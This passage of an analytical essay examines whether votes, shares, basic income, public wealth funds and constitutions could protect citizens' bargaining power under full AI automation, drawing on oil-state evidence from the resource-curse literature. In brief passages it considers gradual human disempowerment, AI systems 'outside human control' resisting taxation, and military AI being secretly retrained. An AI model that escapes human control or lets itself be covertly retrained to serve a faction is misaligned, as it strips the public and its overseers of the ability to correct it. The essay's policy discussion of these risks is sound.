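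Automation would reverse much of this. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, and machines might put down protests better than police officers can. The rich would also have more to lose from elections. Most people might live on welfare payments and could vote to raise them, while the rich could no longer say they had earned their wealth by working. Schools and clinics for ordinary people would no longer contribute to economic growth. Garfinkel estimated about an 80% chance that, if states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than today.

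The figure rests heavily on a long record of dictatorship in societies that were poor and mostly illiterate. One reader replied that some trends that lasted two centuries went on to last many more. Garfinkel himself warns against putting much trust in any theory of democratisation. The economic argument is more persuasive than the historical average, but the need for labour cannot have been enough to produce democracy, because rulers needed farm labour for thousands of years without giving farmers the vote.

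In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Carles Boix (2021) links democracy to the kind of labour that owners needed. The first factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled workers, who were easy to find. Wages were low, inequality rose and only well-to-do men could vote, if anyone could. From about 1900, assembly lines and electric motors required workers with more skill. Their wages rose, the gap between rich and poor narrowed, and the rich had less to fear from a majority that could tax them. In the decades after 1945, three-quarters of the countries in the richest fifth were democracies, compared with 9 per cent of those in the poorest two-fifths.

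Boix expects owners to take the entire return from production under full automation, which would remove this support for democracy. But he also gives a reason for hope that Garfinkel leaves out. People value an extra pound less as they get richer, so very rich owners may accept higher taxes. In the bargaining example, the owners could give the citizens 100 a year, twice their income before the machines, and keep nearly nine-tenths of what they have. Elections would also push politicians in rich democracies to respond before the damage went too far, provided voters could still remove governments when the change came.

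### The intelligence curse

Garfinkel was mainly interested in elections, while Rudolf Laine asked what would happen to ambition. In "Capital, AGI, and human ambition", an essay that Drago quotes at length in *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine argued that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Brilliant engineers are rare, few rich people can recognise one, and the best often care about something other than pay. A talented person without money can therefore charge a lot for their work, or start a company and beat richer rivals. Once an AI system can do the work, anyone with enough money can run a thousand copies of the best engineer. The rich then no longer need talented outsiders, and those outsiders have no way to become rich. People might live comfortably in such a society, but most would remain in the social position they started in.

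Drago named the problem, and he and Laine then developed it in a series of essays of the same name. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. The first reason explains a lot of kindness that looks unselfish. Silicon Valley technology companies have given their engineers free meals and done their laundry because rivals were trying to hire them. Governments pay for schools, roads and fair courts partly because these raise the tax that people can pay later.

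With labour-replacing AI, that spending would bring no return. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents still want human teachers for their children, the state would have no financial reason to fund the school. They compare AI to oil, which lets some governments prosper without taxing their citizens much. They expect AI to create a stronger temptation to spend little on citizens, because an oil state still needs some people to run its industry, army and offices, and its rulers know that the oil will run out.

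They add that states compete, so a country that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens might fall behind one that spent the money on more computers. How much this matters depends on how much the support costs. A rich country whose economy grew tenfold could probably afford the $40,000 income described earlier for a long time, unless it was in a very close race with another state or at war.

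A bigger difficulty is that automation directly removes only the first of their two reasons, since people who earn nothing can still vote. Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't settle everything, and cite Norway, a well-run democracy before it found oil, as a country that escaped the resource curse. They doubt that dictatorships would treat people as well, because a ruler with advanced surveillance and armed drones could spot a revolt early and crush it. This is plausible, but it implies that the intelligence curse mainly threatens people whose governments are already unaccountable. To show that it also threatens working democracies, one must explain how the vote would lose its power.

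The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in "The Turing Trap" (2022) that when machines imitate people instead of making them more productive, workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. Drago and Laine apply the same idea to governments as well as employers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues try to explain how votes could lose their force. They distinguish deliberate ways of keeping institutions working in people's interest, such as voting, boycotting a company or suing the government, from ways that nobody intends. For example, a shop stocks what people want because people have wages to spend, and a ministry is limited by what its own clerks will tolerate. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended ways matter more, and that people overlook them because they have always been there.

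As AI systems replaced clerks, judges' assistants, police officers and advisers, people would lose the unintended influence they have because their work is needed. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Voters would find it harder to understand what their government was doing, and AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence both politicians and public opinion. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and governments that insisted on human decisions would be slower than their rivals. The main difference from the intelligence curse, in which powerful people stay in charge and stop caring about everyone else, is that the powerful may lose control too.

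The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their influence shrinks. Suppose the citizens in the bargaining example use their votes to obtain 80 of the 1,000. They have more than the 50 they used to get, but their share has fallen from a half to 8 per cent, and others decide how to use nearly all the country's resources. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs even as total output grows, for instance because the owners of machines outbid them for land and energy.

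A comfortable population could easily miss the relative loss, which might still lead to the absolute loss. Redistribution would not necessarily prevent this. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are like the cook who lives on a state payment and has no leverage over the state. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state has gained leverage over the people it pays, since it can threaten to stop paying.

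Kulveit and colleagues overstate their case when they write that institutions have stayed in line with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". The claim is hard to test because they have no example of a modern society that ran without its people, and Acemoglu and Robinson's account of votes for women suggests that changed beliefs can also win rights. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that dependence on people is one of several things that have kept institutions in line with human interests, and that claim is still worrying.

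Amodei makes roughly that modest claim. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy needs the population as a whole, and that without this leverage the implicit social contract "may stop working". He has in mind a democracy where a few people have become so rich that they effectively control government policy. The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 per cent of American GDP, or about $600 billion today, and Amodei notes that Elon Musk already has more. He offers these figures as a sign of concentrated wealth, but they do not show that voters have lost control. He mostly defers to other writers on the link between labour and democracy, though his acceptance of the argument is notable because he heads a company building AI systems.

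### Slaves, migrant workers and children

The obvious objection to all these arguments is that how well people are treated often doesn't depend on whether they are needed. Planters in the American South needed slaves to grow cotton but treated them appallingly. Migrant workers build the cities of the Gulf states but have almost no say in government. Rich countries, meanwhile, feed, school and protect children without needing their labour.

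The bargaining example can be applied to slavery. Suppose that a planter and a slave together produce 100, and that the planter could again make 10 alone. A slave who refuses to work faces a flogging or worse, which we can count as −60. The surplus is now 150 (100 − 10 + 60), and adding half of it to −60 leaves the slave with only 15. The planter depends on the work just as much as the owners in the first example did, but the threat of violence means the slave gains very little from that dependence.

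A migrant worker's difficulty is usually different, because an employer who can cancel a visa and recruit someone else next week does not need any particular worker, even if the country could not function without migrants as a group. Migrants could gain a lot by striking together, but governments that rely on them often make that illegal. The farmers of Garfinkel's 5,000 years were in a similar position, since they fed everyone but lived in scattered villages and faced armed landlords.

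An employer's need for workers also doesn't protect the rights those workers already have. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War. From the 1890s, Southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to take it away from most of them, even though landowners still depended on their labour. This is a clear exception to Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that the rich can't take the vote back.

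The case of children is harder to answer. Governments may be investing in future workers, as Drago and Laine would expect, but rich countries also protect severely disabled children who will never hold a job. People can evidently look after others on a large scale without needing anything from them. They do it because they love their own children and feel for other people's, and because the adults who care can vote, sue and complain on a child's behalf. Children have very little power of their own. A child in a bad home can't just leave, and depends on a teacher or neighbour noticing. Under full automation, adults too would rely on being cared about, and it is not clear who would look after them as parents look after children. But they would start with votes and legal rights that children lack.

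These cases show that people can do well without being needed, and that being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. They are still consistent with a narrower claim, that people can win concessions from rulers and employers who do not care about them if they can jointly withhold something that the other side cannot replace, do without or take by force. For most people that has meant their work, their taxes or their service as soldiers. Under full automation they would have no work and little tax to withhold, and automated armies and police would remove the need for them as soldiers. People might still live well, perhaps better than now, but they would be relying on votes, property, law and goodwill without this power to back them up.

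## Political theory: whether ownership, votes and law could replace that power

Most people already have some protection that doesn't depend on their work. They can vote, own property, claim a pension and take the government to court. Whether these protections, or new ones, would be enough under full automation depends on who could take them away and what they would lose by doing so.

### The commitment problem

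A government can promise every citizen $40,000 a year and pay it this year, but it can't bind whoever governs in 2060 to keep paying. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is weak if whoever makes it, or their successor, will later have both a reason and the power to break it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor want the vote because they can't trust the rich to keep paying once the danger of revolt has passed.

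Congress can change the terms of Social Security, the American pension that Moravec hoped to extend to everyone. Ephram Nestor paid into it for nineteen years and began to draw his pension in 1955. The next year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. Nestor sued, and in 1960 the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that workers have no property right in their future benefits because Congress had kept the power to change them.

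A government that stopped everyone's pension today would face furious voters, as well as strikes by younger workers who hoped to retire one day. Under full automation it would face only the voters, but it would also gain less by breaking its promise. The $40,000 income would take 3.6 per cent of American output after tenfold growth but only 0.36 per cent after hundredfold growth, and owners that rich might not bother to fight over it.

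Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition has a natural stopping point. Competition between states seems a greater danger to the payments than greed.

### A century of rising social spending

Barnett and colleagues think the fear is overdone. They report that public spending in developed countries on pensions, health care, disability support and other social programmes has risen from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in the twenty-first. Much of the money goes to people who are least able to work productively, such as the old and the disabled. These people have little labour to withhold, yet governments have become more generous to them as countries have grown richer.

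Barnett and colleagues argue that if the rich could coordinate well enough to block redistribution, they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago, and welfare programmes would not be among the largest items in most budgets. They add that campaign spending has only small effects on how people vote. Even popular leaders struggle to cut pensions. In 2005 a newly re-elected George W. Bush tried to move part of Social Security into private accounts, but his own party, which controlled Congress, never brought the plan to a vote.

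Social spending has risen over the long run. In 1930 Germany led the world with just under 5 per cent of national income, and the United States spent less than 1 per cent, according to the economic historian Peter Lindert. But the rise has not been continuous, though Barnett and colleagues claim it has. Sweden's social spending fell from about a third of national income in the early 1990s to about a quarter, while the country grew richer. The rich don't always lose, either. The top rate of American income tax has fallen from 91 per cent in the 1950s to 37 per cent now.

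A more serious difficulty is that most welfare states are largely a way for workers to insure themselves. Workers pay in while they have jobs and draw out when they are old or ill, so a worker who votes for higher pensions is partly voting to save more. Under full automation, one group would own the machines and pay the taxes, and a much larger group would receive the money. The history of social insurance therefore provides little evidence of how willing the owners would be to pay.

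Governments also needed labour throughout that century. The effect of that need can be partly separated from the power of organised workers. Since 1985, the share of employees in trade unions has halved across the rich countries, from about 30 to 15 per cent, yet social spending has risen. Ageing populations explain part of the rise, but voters evidently can defend benefits without strong unions. Whether they could do so if their labour were not needed at all is untested, because no country on record has been in that position.

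### Basic income and the taxes behind it

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out which taxes could fund it once there is little pay left to tax. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, as they disclose in a shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026).)

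They begin with a stage in which people earn little but still consume most of what the economy makes. Their main tool at this stage is a tax on consumption. Suppose the government adds 25 per cent to the price of everything people buy. A woman with $1 million in shares can then buy only $800,000 worth of goods. The tax takes a fifth of her existing wealth whether she spends it this year or in ten years, so it gives her no reason to invest less. An annual tax on the return from her shares would discourage saving, and they think early taxes on robots or computing power would too. However, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model in which taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs.

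A consumption tax alone usually takes a larger share of income from poorer people, because they spend more of what they earn. Paying out the revenue as an equal basic income reverses this. Someone who spends $40,000 a year, tax included, pays $8,000 in tax, while someone who spends $4 million pays $800,000, and both receive the same payment. Growiec and colleagues find that such a scheme reduces inequality in the long run even if nearly all income goes to capital, but that the result reverses if the government spends the revenue on capital investment or AI subsidies instead. A government that had stopped caring about its citizens could collect the tax just as well.

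In a second, more speculative stage, AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything in more data centres and power plants. People then consume so little of total output that a tax on their purchases raises too little. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a forest, where cutting more today leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, society should tax the machines' capital each year at the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent. If the capital were worth $100 trillion and grew by 20 per cent a year before tax, people would get $4 trillion in the first year and about $4.6 trillion in the second.

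The Harvard economist Weinzierl (2025), who discussed an earlier draft of the paper, asked why AI systems outside human control would let anyone tax them. The same question applies to human owners with private security and influence over the government. Drago and Laine would try to prevent the second stage by banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

AI companies have proposed payments of this kind. Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that governments might need a basic income funded by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). The essay rightly lists tax policy and the balance of power between state and society as separate problems, since a basic income solves only the first.

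OpenAI's proposals include safety nets that would start paying automatically, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*. An automatic trigger gives some protection because opponents would need a majority to stop the payments, whereas without the trigger supporters would need one to start them. But an ordinary majority could still stop them, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory", so they bind nobody.

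A company can also voluntarily commit to sharing exceptional profits, which Korinek and Lockwood call a windfall clause. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2019, when it set up a profit-making arm. It limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it dropped the limit and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit has probably gained from this if OpenAI does only fairly well, but it will have given up most of the windfall if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income, which is the case the limit was meant for.

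### Shares in private hands

Owning shares looks safer than receiving a payment because ownership doesn't have to be renewed each year, but governments do sometimes take property. In 2008 Argentina's government, with the approval of Congress, took over the country's private pension accounts, worth nearly $30 billion, and moved their holders into the state system.

Small owners have some protection because they own the same kind of asset as the rich. A government that seized all shares in AI companies would have to fight the most powerful people in the country. But it could more easily take only from small owners, for example by abolishing the type of account they use. Company founders can also keep control while selling most of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta but has most of the votes, so ordinary shareholders receive dividends but cannot decide whether the company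 pays them.

Many people own no shares. Universal basic capital would give everyone some, preferably before the shares became very valuable. Korinek and Lockwood describe this as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares bring in little but wages survive, and if AI replaces workers, the shares should pay much more. The idea has support on the American right. Vice-President J. D. Vance said President Trump favoured giving Americans a stake in AI companies, with a preference for "pre-distribution" over cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. The United States already gives each child born between 2025 and 2028 an investment account with $1,000. At 7 per cent a year, that will be worth about $3,400 when the child turns eighteen, so a scheme meant to replace wages would have to be far larger.

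People can also lose their shares by selling them. In the early 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of Russian industry. A law against selling would prevent this, but it would leave owners with little more than a right to dividends, and the legislature that passed the law could change that right.

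### A public fund

A government could instead hold the shares for everyone, as Norway does with its oil fund, and pay out some of the returns, as Alaska does. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill to create such a fund. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock that would transfer half of each company to the public (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The proposal seems popular, as 69 per cent of respondents to one survey supported making the companies hand over half their stock (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026).

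Fortune (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5 per cent dividend could give every American $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. However, the companies would have to pay the same amount to their other shareholders, bringing the total to $700 billion a year, which is more than all S&P 500 companies paid in dividends in 2024. AI companies also currently need their cash to build data centres. To pay every adult $40,000 a year at the same rate of return, the fund would have to grow to about $216 trillion, or 31 times its starting size.

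The fund would also have voting power. According to Senator Bernie Sanders's office, a seven-member commission would use the public's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would not vote the shares themselves, so their leverage would depend on how much control they had over the politicians who appoint the commission. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the plan gives the government major control over these companies and a motive never to let them fail. That motive could also make the government reluctant to restrain a dangerous but profitable company.

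A "one-time" levy raises a commitment problem. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a surprise tax on existing capital is very efficient, because investors can't undo what they have already built. But a government that has done this once may do it again, and investors who expect a second levy will build less. Korinek and Lockwood therefore regard such a tax as impractical and prefer that governments acquire shares in other ways, for example by investing tax revenue. Citizens, by contrast, worry that a later Congress might sell the fund's shares or spend the dividends on something else. With a required payout, which Drago and Laine recommend, people would at least notice if their cheque failed to arrive.

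### Votes and constitutions

All these arrangements depend on law, so they also depend heavily on the vote. Politicians who lose elections lose their jobs, which gives voters leverage to defend everything else they have. But a government that cancels an election takes away voters' means of punishing it, so the deterrent has to come from outside the electoral system.

In the past, people have often defended elected governments by refusing to work for those trying to overthrow them. In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and a general strike stopped the trains and cut off gas and electricity. The coup collapsed within days. If machines had run the ministries and power stations, and had obeyed whoever held Berlin, the strike would have achieved very little. Losing this defence is probably the most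 serious weakness of relying on votes under full automation. It also suggests that people should stay in charge of soldiers, police and election offices long after machines could do the work more cheaply.

Drago and Laine also propose more ordinary reforms, including limits on campaign money and stronger laws against corruption. They want courts and legislatures to work faster as well. A court that takes two years to rule on a decision would be a weak check on a president who could use AI to make it and carry it out in an afternoon.

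A constitution can stop an ordinary majority from repealing a promise. Drago and Laine suggest a constitutional duty on governments to meet people's basic needs, and Germany has something close to this. Its constitutional court ruled in 2010 that human dignity, which the constitution protects, entitles everyone to enough for a minimally decent life. In 2019 the court used this right to stop job centres from cutting a claimant's basic benefit by more than 30 per cent for refusing work. Parliament can't remove the protection of human dignity from the constitution, even by a unanimous vote.

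South Africa's experience was less encouraging. Its constitution promises access to adequate housing, and in 2000 the constitutional court found that the government had failed Irene Grootboom and her neighbours, who were living in makeshift shelters on a sports field. But the state had to act only "within its available resources", so the court did not order it to give her a house. She died eight years later, still living in a shack. In a fully automated economy, a government's claim that it lacked the resources would be much harder to believe. Yet judges rely on the government to enforce their rulings, and a government that controls judicial appointments can replace judges as they retire with others who will rule the way it wants.

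### Keeping people needed

Drago and Laine doubt that laws alone would last, because the intelligence curse would weaken the incentive to keep them. Their plan has three parts, avert, diffuse and democratise, and the last includes the reforms of elections and courts. Averting means using technical defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring sewage for new viruses, so that fear of a catastrophe does not lead governments to put all powerful AI in a few hands. Diffusing means spreading AI widely, at first by building tools that make workers more valuable instead of replacing them. These parts can conflict, because wide access to powerful AI helps terrorists as well as small businesses, and the plan works only if the defences keep up with the threats.

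In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) makes the economic case for tools that augment workers. If machines had only automated the work done in ancient Greece, people would have plenty of clay pots but no modern medicine, and about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Yet engineers and managers find it easier to copy an existing job than to invent a new one, so he thinks they automate more than is good for society. Taxes could correct this, but Korinek and Lockwood note that steering technology to favour workers stops working once labour has lost most of its value. Drago and Laine accept that augmentation can't last for ever and mainly hope to gain time.

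The law could also require employers to use people. In October 2024 dockworkers on the American east and gulf coasts went on strike for three days, and later won a contract that raises pay by 62 per cent over six years and restricts automation. They got it because the ports could not run without them. The contract expires in September 2030, and if the ports can manage without dockworkers by then, the union will have much less to bargain with. A permanent law would outlast the contract, but the dockworkers would then depend on whoever could repeal it, and shippers would have a reason to use ports in countries without such a law.

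Weinzierl doubts that a basic income would be enough for people who have lost their careers and suggests subsidising meaningful work that pays little or nothing. This might help with status, but it would not restore bargaining power, because the government wouldn't need the work it was paying for and would save money if those workers went on strike.

### AI systems that serve the public

In the longer run, Drago and Laine want everyone to have personally loyal AI agents that earn money by drawing on their owner's taste and local knowledge. Under full automation, however, machines could supply both, so this income would come from owning the agents and the computers they run on. A person who rents her agent from a large company could lose it overnight. If she ran a freely available model on her own machine, she would be much harder to cut off, but she would still need electricity and chips,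 and her agent might not be able to compete with a large company's.

Such AI systems may be more useful for politics than for income. They could track which companies had lobbied for a bill, or help millions of people negotiate together when organising them would otherwise cost too much. Drago and Laine also suggest using AI to enforce contracts automatically. This would reduce the commitment problem, because people would depend less on a promise of future payments if nobody could switch the payment system off. Similarly, military robots could be designed to refuse to act against an elected parliament, as some soldiers would. Both safeguards would fail if someone could secretly retrain or replace the machines, and the people best placed to do that are often the ones the safeguards are meant to restrain.

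The table compares the substitutes on the assumption that automation is complete.

| Substitute | Who controls it | How easily someone could revoke it | Income or leverage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shares | Owners, though founders may hold most of the votes | Fairly hard while small and large owners have the same legal protection | Income; leverage only for large or organised owners |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens, under rules set by the legislature | Fairly hard once people own the shares, but they may sell them | Income; a little leverage if owners vote together |
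| Public wealth fund | Appointed managers or commissioners | Moderately easy: a new law could sell the shares or redirect the payout | Income; leverage over companies, held by the managers |
| Basic income from taxes | Government and legislature | Easy: an ordinary majority can cut it | Income |
| Votes | Citizens, through institutions that officials run | Hard in an established democracy, but easier if machines run the state and obey whoever is in charge | Leverage, which can secure income |
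| Constitutional guarantees | Courts, with officials to enforce their rulings | Hard to repeal, easier to ignore or reinterpret | Income; some leverage through lawsuits |
| AI systems that serve the public | Whoever can retrain them or cut off their computing power | Easy if rented, harder if people run their own | Some of both |
| Laws that keep people needed | Legislature | Moderately easy, and more tempting as machines get cheaper | Both, while the law lasts |

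## Country comparisons: states that do not depend on their citizens' work

Oil states are the closest evidence we have of what full automation might do to people's bargaining power. A government that owns a large oilfield can pay its police, build hospitals and import food without needing much work or tax from most of its people. If governments look after people mainly because they need their work and taxes, oil governments should look after them less.

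### Rent and the resource curse

In economics, rent is income beyond what it takes to bring something to market. If it costs $15 to produce a barrel of oil, including a normal profit, and the barrel sells for $70, the other $55 is rent. A rentier state gets most of its income from rent and taxes its citizens little. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes a definition by the economist Hazem Beblawi, who added that only a few people in such a state generate the wealth, while the majority distribute or use it. That would describe a fully automated country fairly well, with machines in place of oil wells.

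The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more civil wars and less democracy than similar countries without them. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after it. Democracy matters most here, because it is the main way people with no labour to withhold could still put pressure on a government.

Ross describes three ways oil could hold democracy back. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, a country can grow rich on oil without its people getting the education and skilled jobs that usually help them to organise. All three could apply to a government that lived on the income from machines.

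### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to estimate how oil exports affected a country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. The model allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's score five years earlier. A state as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria was in 1995, when fuel exports came to about 45 per cent of GDP, lost about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not lower the score. This fits the theory, since farming employs far more people for each dollar it earns.

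Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. In Ross's model, an oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Low taxes seemed to explain only a modest part of this. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent when Ross accounted for how much governments relied on taxing people and firms.

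Comparing countries with one another can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and a model can adjust only for measured differences. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of differences that never change, even unmeasured ones. Ross also tried this, and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

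In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) studied 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, using data going back to 1800. More resource wealth went with less democracy in only eight of these countries and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. A wider analysis of 163 countries also found no sign that resource wealth reduced democracy.

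Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. The first was that comparing a country with its own past is not enough. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 over twenty years, while a similar state without oil goes from 20 to 60. The oil state has improved, but oil may have kept its score 30 points lower than it would otherwise have been. This objection applies only to the part of the earlier study that looked at resource-rich countries alone.

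Their second objection was that most of the two centuries in the data contain almost nothing to test, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced as much as $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments seized the oilfields or forced better terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

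Andersen and Ross's estimate of the effect's size is less secure. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. They also accept that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change. Lall (2016) corrected for missing data and supported their conclusion over Haber and Menaldo's.

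A newer study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), avoids some of these problems by following 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. The year of a peak is hard to predict, and the countries' democracy scores showed no unusual trend before it. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores were about 9 points higher out of 100, relative to the general trend among oil producers. The gain was about 13 points where the peak came after 1980.

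The sequence of events also fits the theory. In the 27 countries with figures, government revenue fell by about 10 per cent of GDP over ten years, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. But a government short of money may make concessions because it can no longer afford to buy support, whether or not it needs its citizens to work.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped new democracies elsewhere to last. They think the small Gulf states distort the comparison because, without oil, they would probably not have survived as separate countries, so there is no oil-free Qatar to compare with the real one. This is a good reason to distrust the largest estimates, but it matters less for the study of declining production, because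 at most seven of its 36 countries are on the peninsula. Brooks and Kurtz (2022) add in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that researchers usually measure what oil sells for rather than the profit it brings, so even the basic data are rough.

Ahmadov (2013) pooled earlier studies in *Oil, Democracy, and Context* and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide that varied considerably by region. The evidence as a whole suggests that since about 1980, oil money has kept oil-rich autocracies roughly 10 points lower on a 100-point scale than they would otherwise be. The true figure could easily be half that, or higher for the largest producers. Ten points is a substantial loss, but only a small part of the gap between Saudi Arabia's lowest score of 1 and Denmark's highest of 92 on the scale used in the 2022 study. Andersen and Ross note that oil seems to help dictatorships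 survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

### What Gulf citizens receive

A government can deny people a vote and still look after them well. Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to illustrate what life might be like after full automation. Qatari citizens make up about 6 per cent of the workforce, and migrants do the rest of the work, as machines would in an automated economy. Citizens can retire at 50, and their minimum pension is worth more than $5,700 a month.

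Gulf governments have also given their citizens jobs. In 2001, the state employed more than 60 per cent of working citizens in most Gulf states, and 90 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that public employees in Arab countries are happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees, probably because they have better pay, more security and lighter workloads. Many young citizens would rather wait unemployed for a state job than take a private one.

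This suggests that people can value a job that the economy doesn't much need. But the job comes with high pay, so the comparison does not show that the job itself makes them happy. It also covers Arab countries generally, including some with little oil, and does not measure how the same people would feel if they received the salary and stayed at home.

Oil wealth doesn't guarantee such generosity. Drago and Laine contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Most people there stayed very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

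Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they think it will keep them in power. Sultan Qaboos of Oman had good reason to think so, since he took over in 1970 during an armed rebellion. Other Gulf rulers responded similarly to the Arab uprisings of 2011. Saudi Arabia announced spending of about $130 billion, which included 60,000 new jobs in the ministry that runs the police. Bahrain, which has much less oil, promised each family about $2,650. Protests broke out anyway, and the government crushed them while Saudi and Emirati forces supported it.

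Citizens are in a weaker position when the state runs short of money. Oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, and Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities. Chan and colleagues, drawing on work by the energy researcher Jim Krane, report that when people objected, the authorities frequently restricted civic life and became more repressive. Citizens won some concessions. Saudi Arabia cut public employees' allowances in September 2016. It restored them seven months later, after activists had called for protests, though it cited better finances.

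The Gulf evidence therefore supports the idea of a comfortable but precarious life better than neglect or utopia. Most citizens of the richest states live well, but they have few ways to defend what they have. Some may not mind. In 2024 Qatar's government held a referendum on ending elections to its advisory council, which had been elected only once. By the official count, about 90 per cent voted in favour. But criticising the ruler is a crime in Qatar, so the result is weak evidence of what people want.

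### The people who do the work

Qatar depends on migrant workers, but being needed has not been enough to give them power. The minimum wage, introduced in 2021, is 1,000 riyals a month (about $275), plus food and housing. The minimum pension for a citizen is about twenty times as much.

Each migrant worker in Qatar is easy to replace, and the government does not let migrants form unions. In August 2022, at least 60 migrant workers protested in Doha because their employer had not paid them for months. The government arrested them and deported some.

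Migrants' conditions have improved somewhat, mostly because of pressure from abroad. After Qatar won the right to host the 2022 football World Cup, foreign unions, journalists and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, campaigned against the country's labour laws. By 2020 the government had ended rules that required most migrants to get their employer's permission to leave Qatar or change jobs.

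Citizens are treated better because of their citizenship rather than their usefulness. This weakens Barnett and colleagues' comparison, which assumes that all of humanity would be in the citizens' position. Under full automation, people in a country that owned few machines might have no claim on the wealth, like people who applied to work in Qatar and were turned away.

### Norway and other democracies

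Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Norway and Botswana have done well out of their resources when so many other countries have done badly. One likely reason is that both had working political institutions before the resource money arrived. When Norway found its first big oilfield in 1969, its governments had answered to parliament since 1884 and all adults had been able to vote since 1913. Norway now keeps its oil money in a state-owned fund, and its politicians have agreed to spend only about the expected return, which they put at 3 per cent a year.

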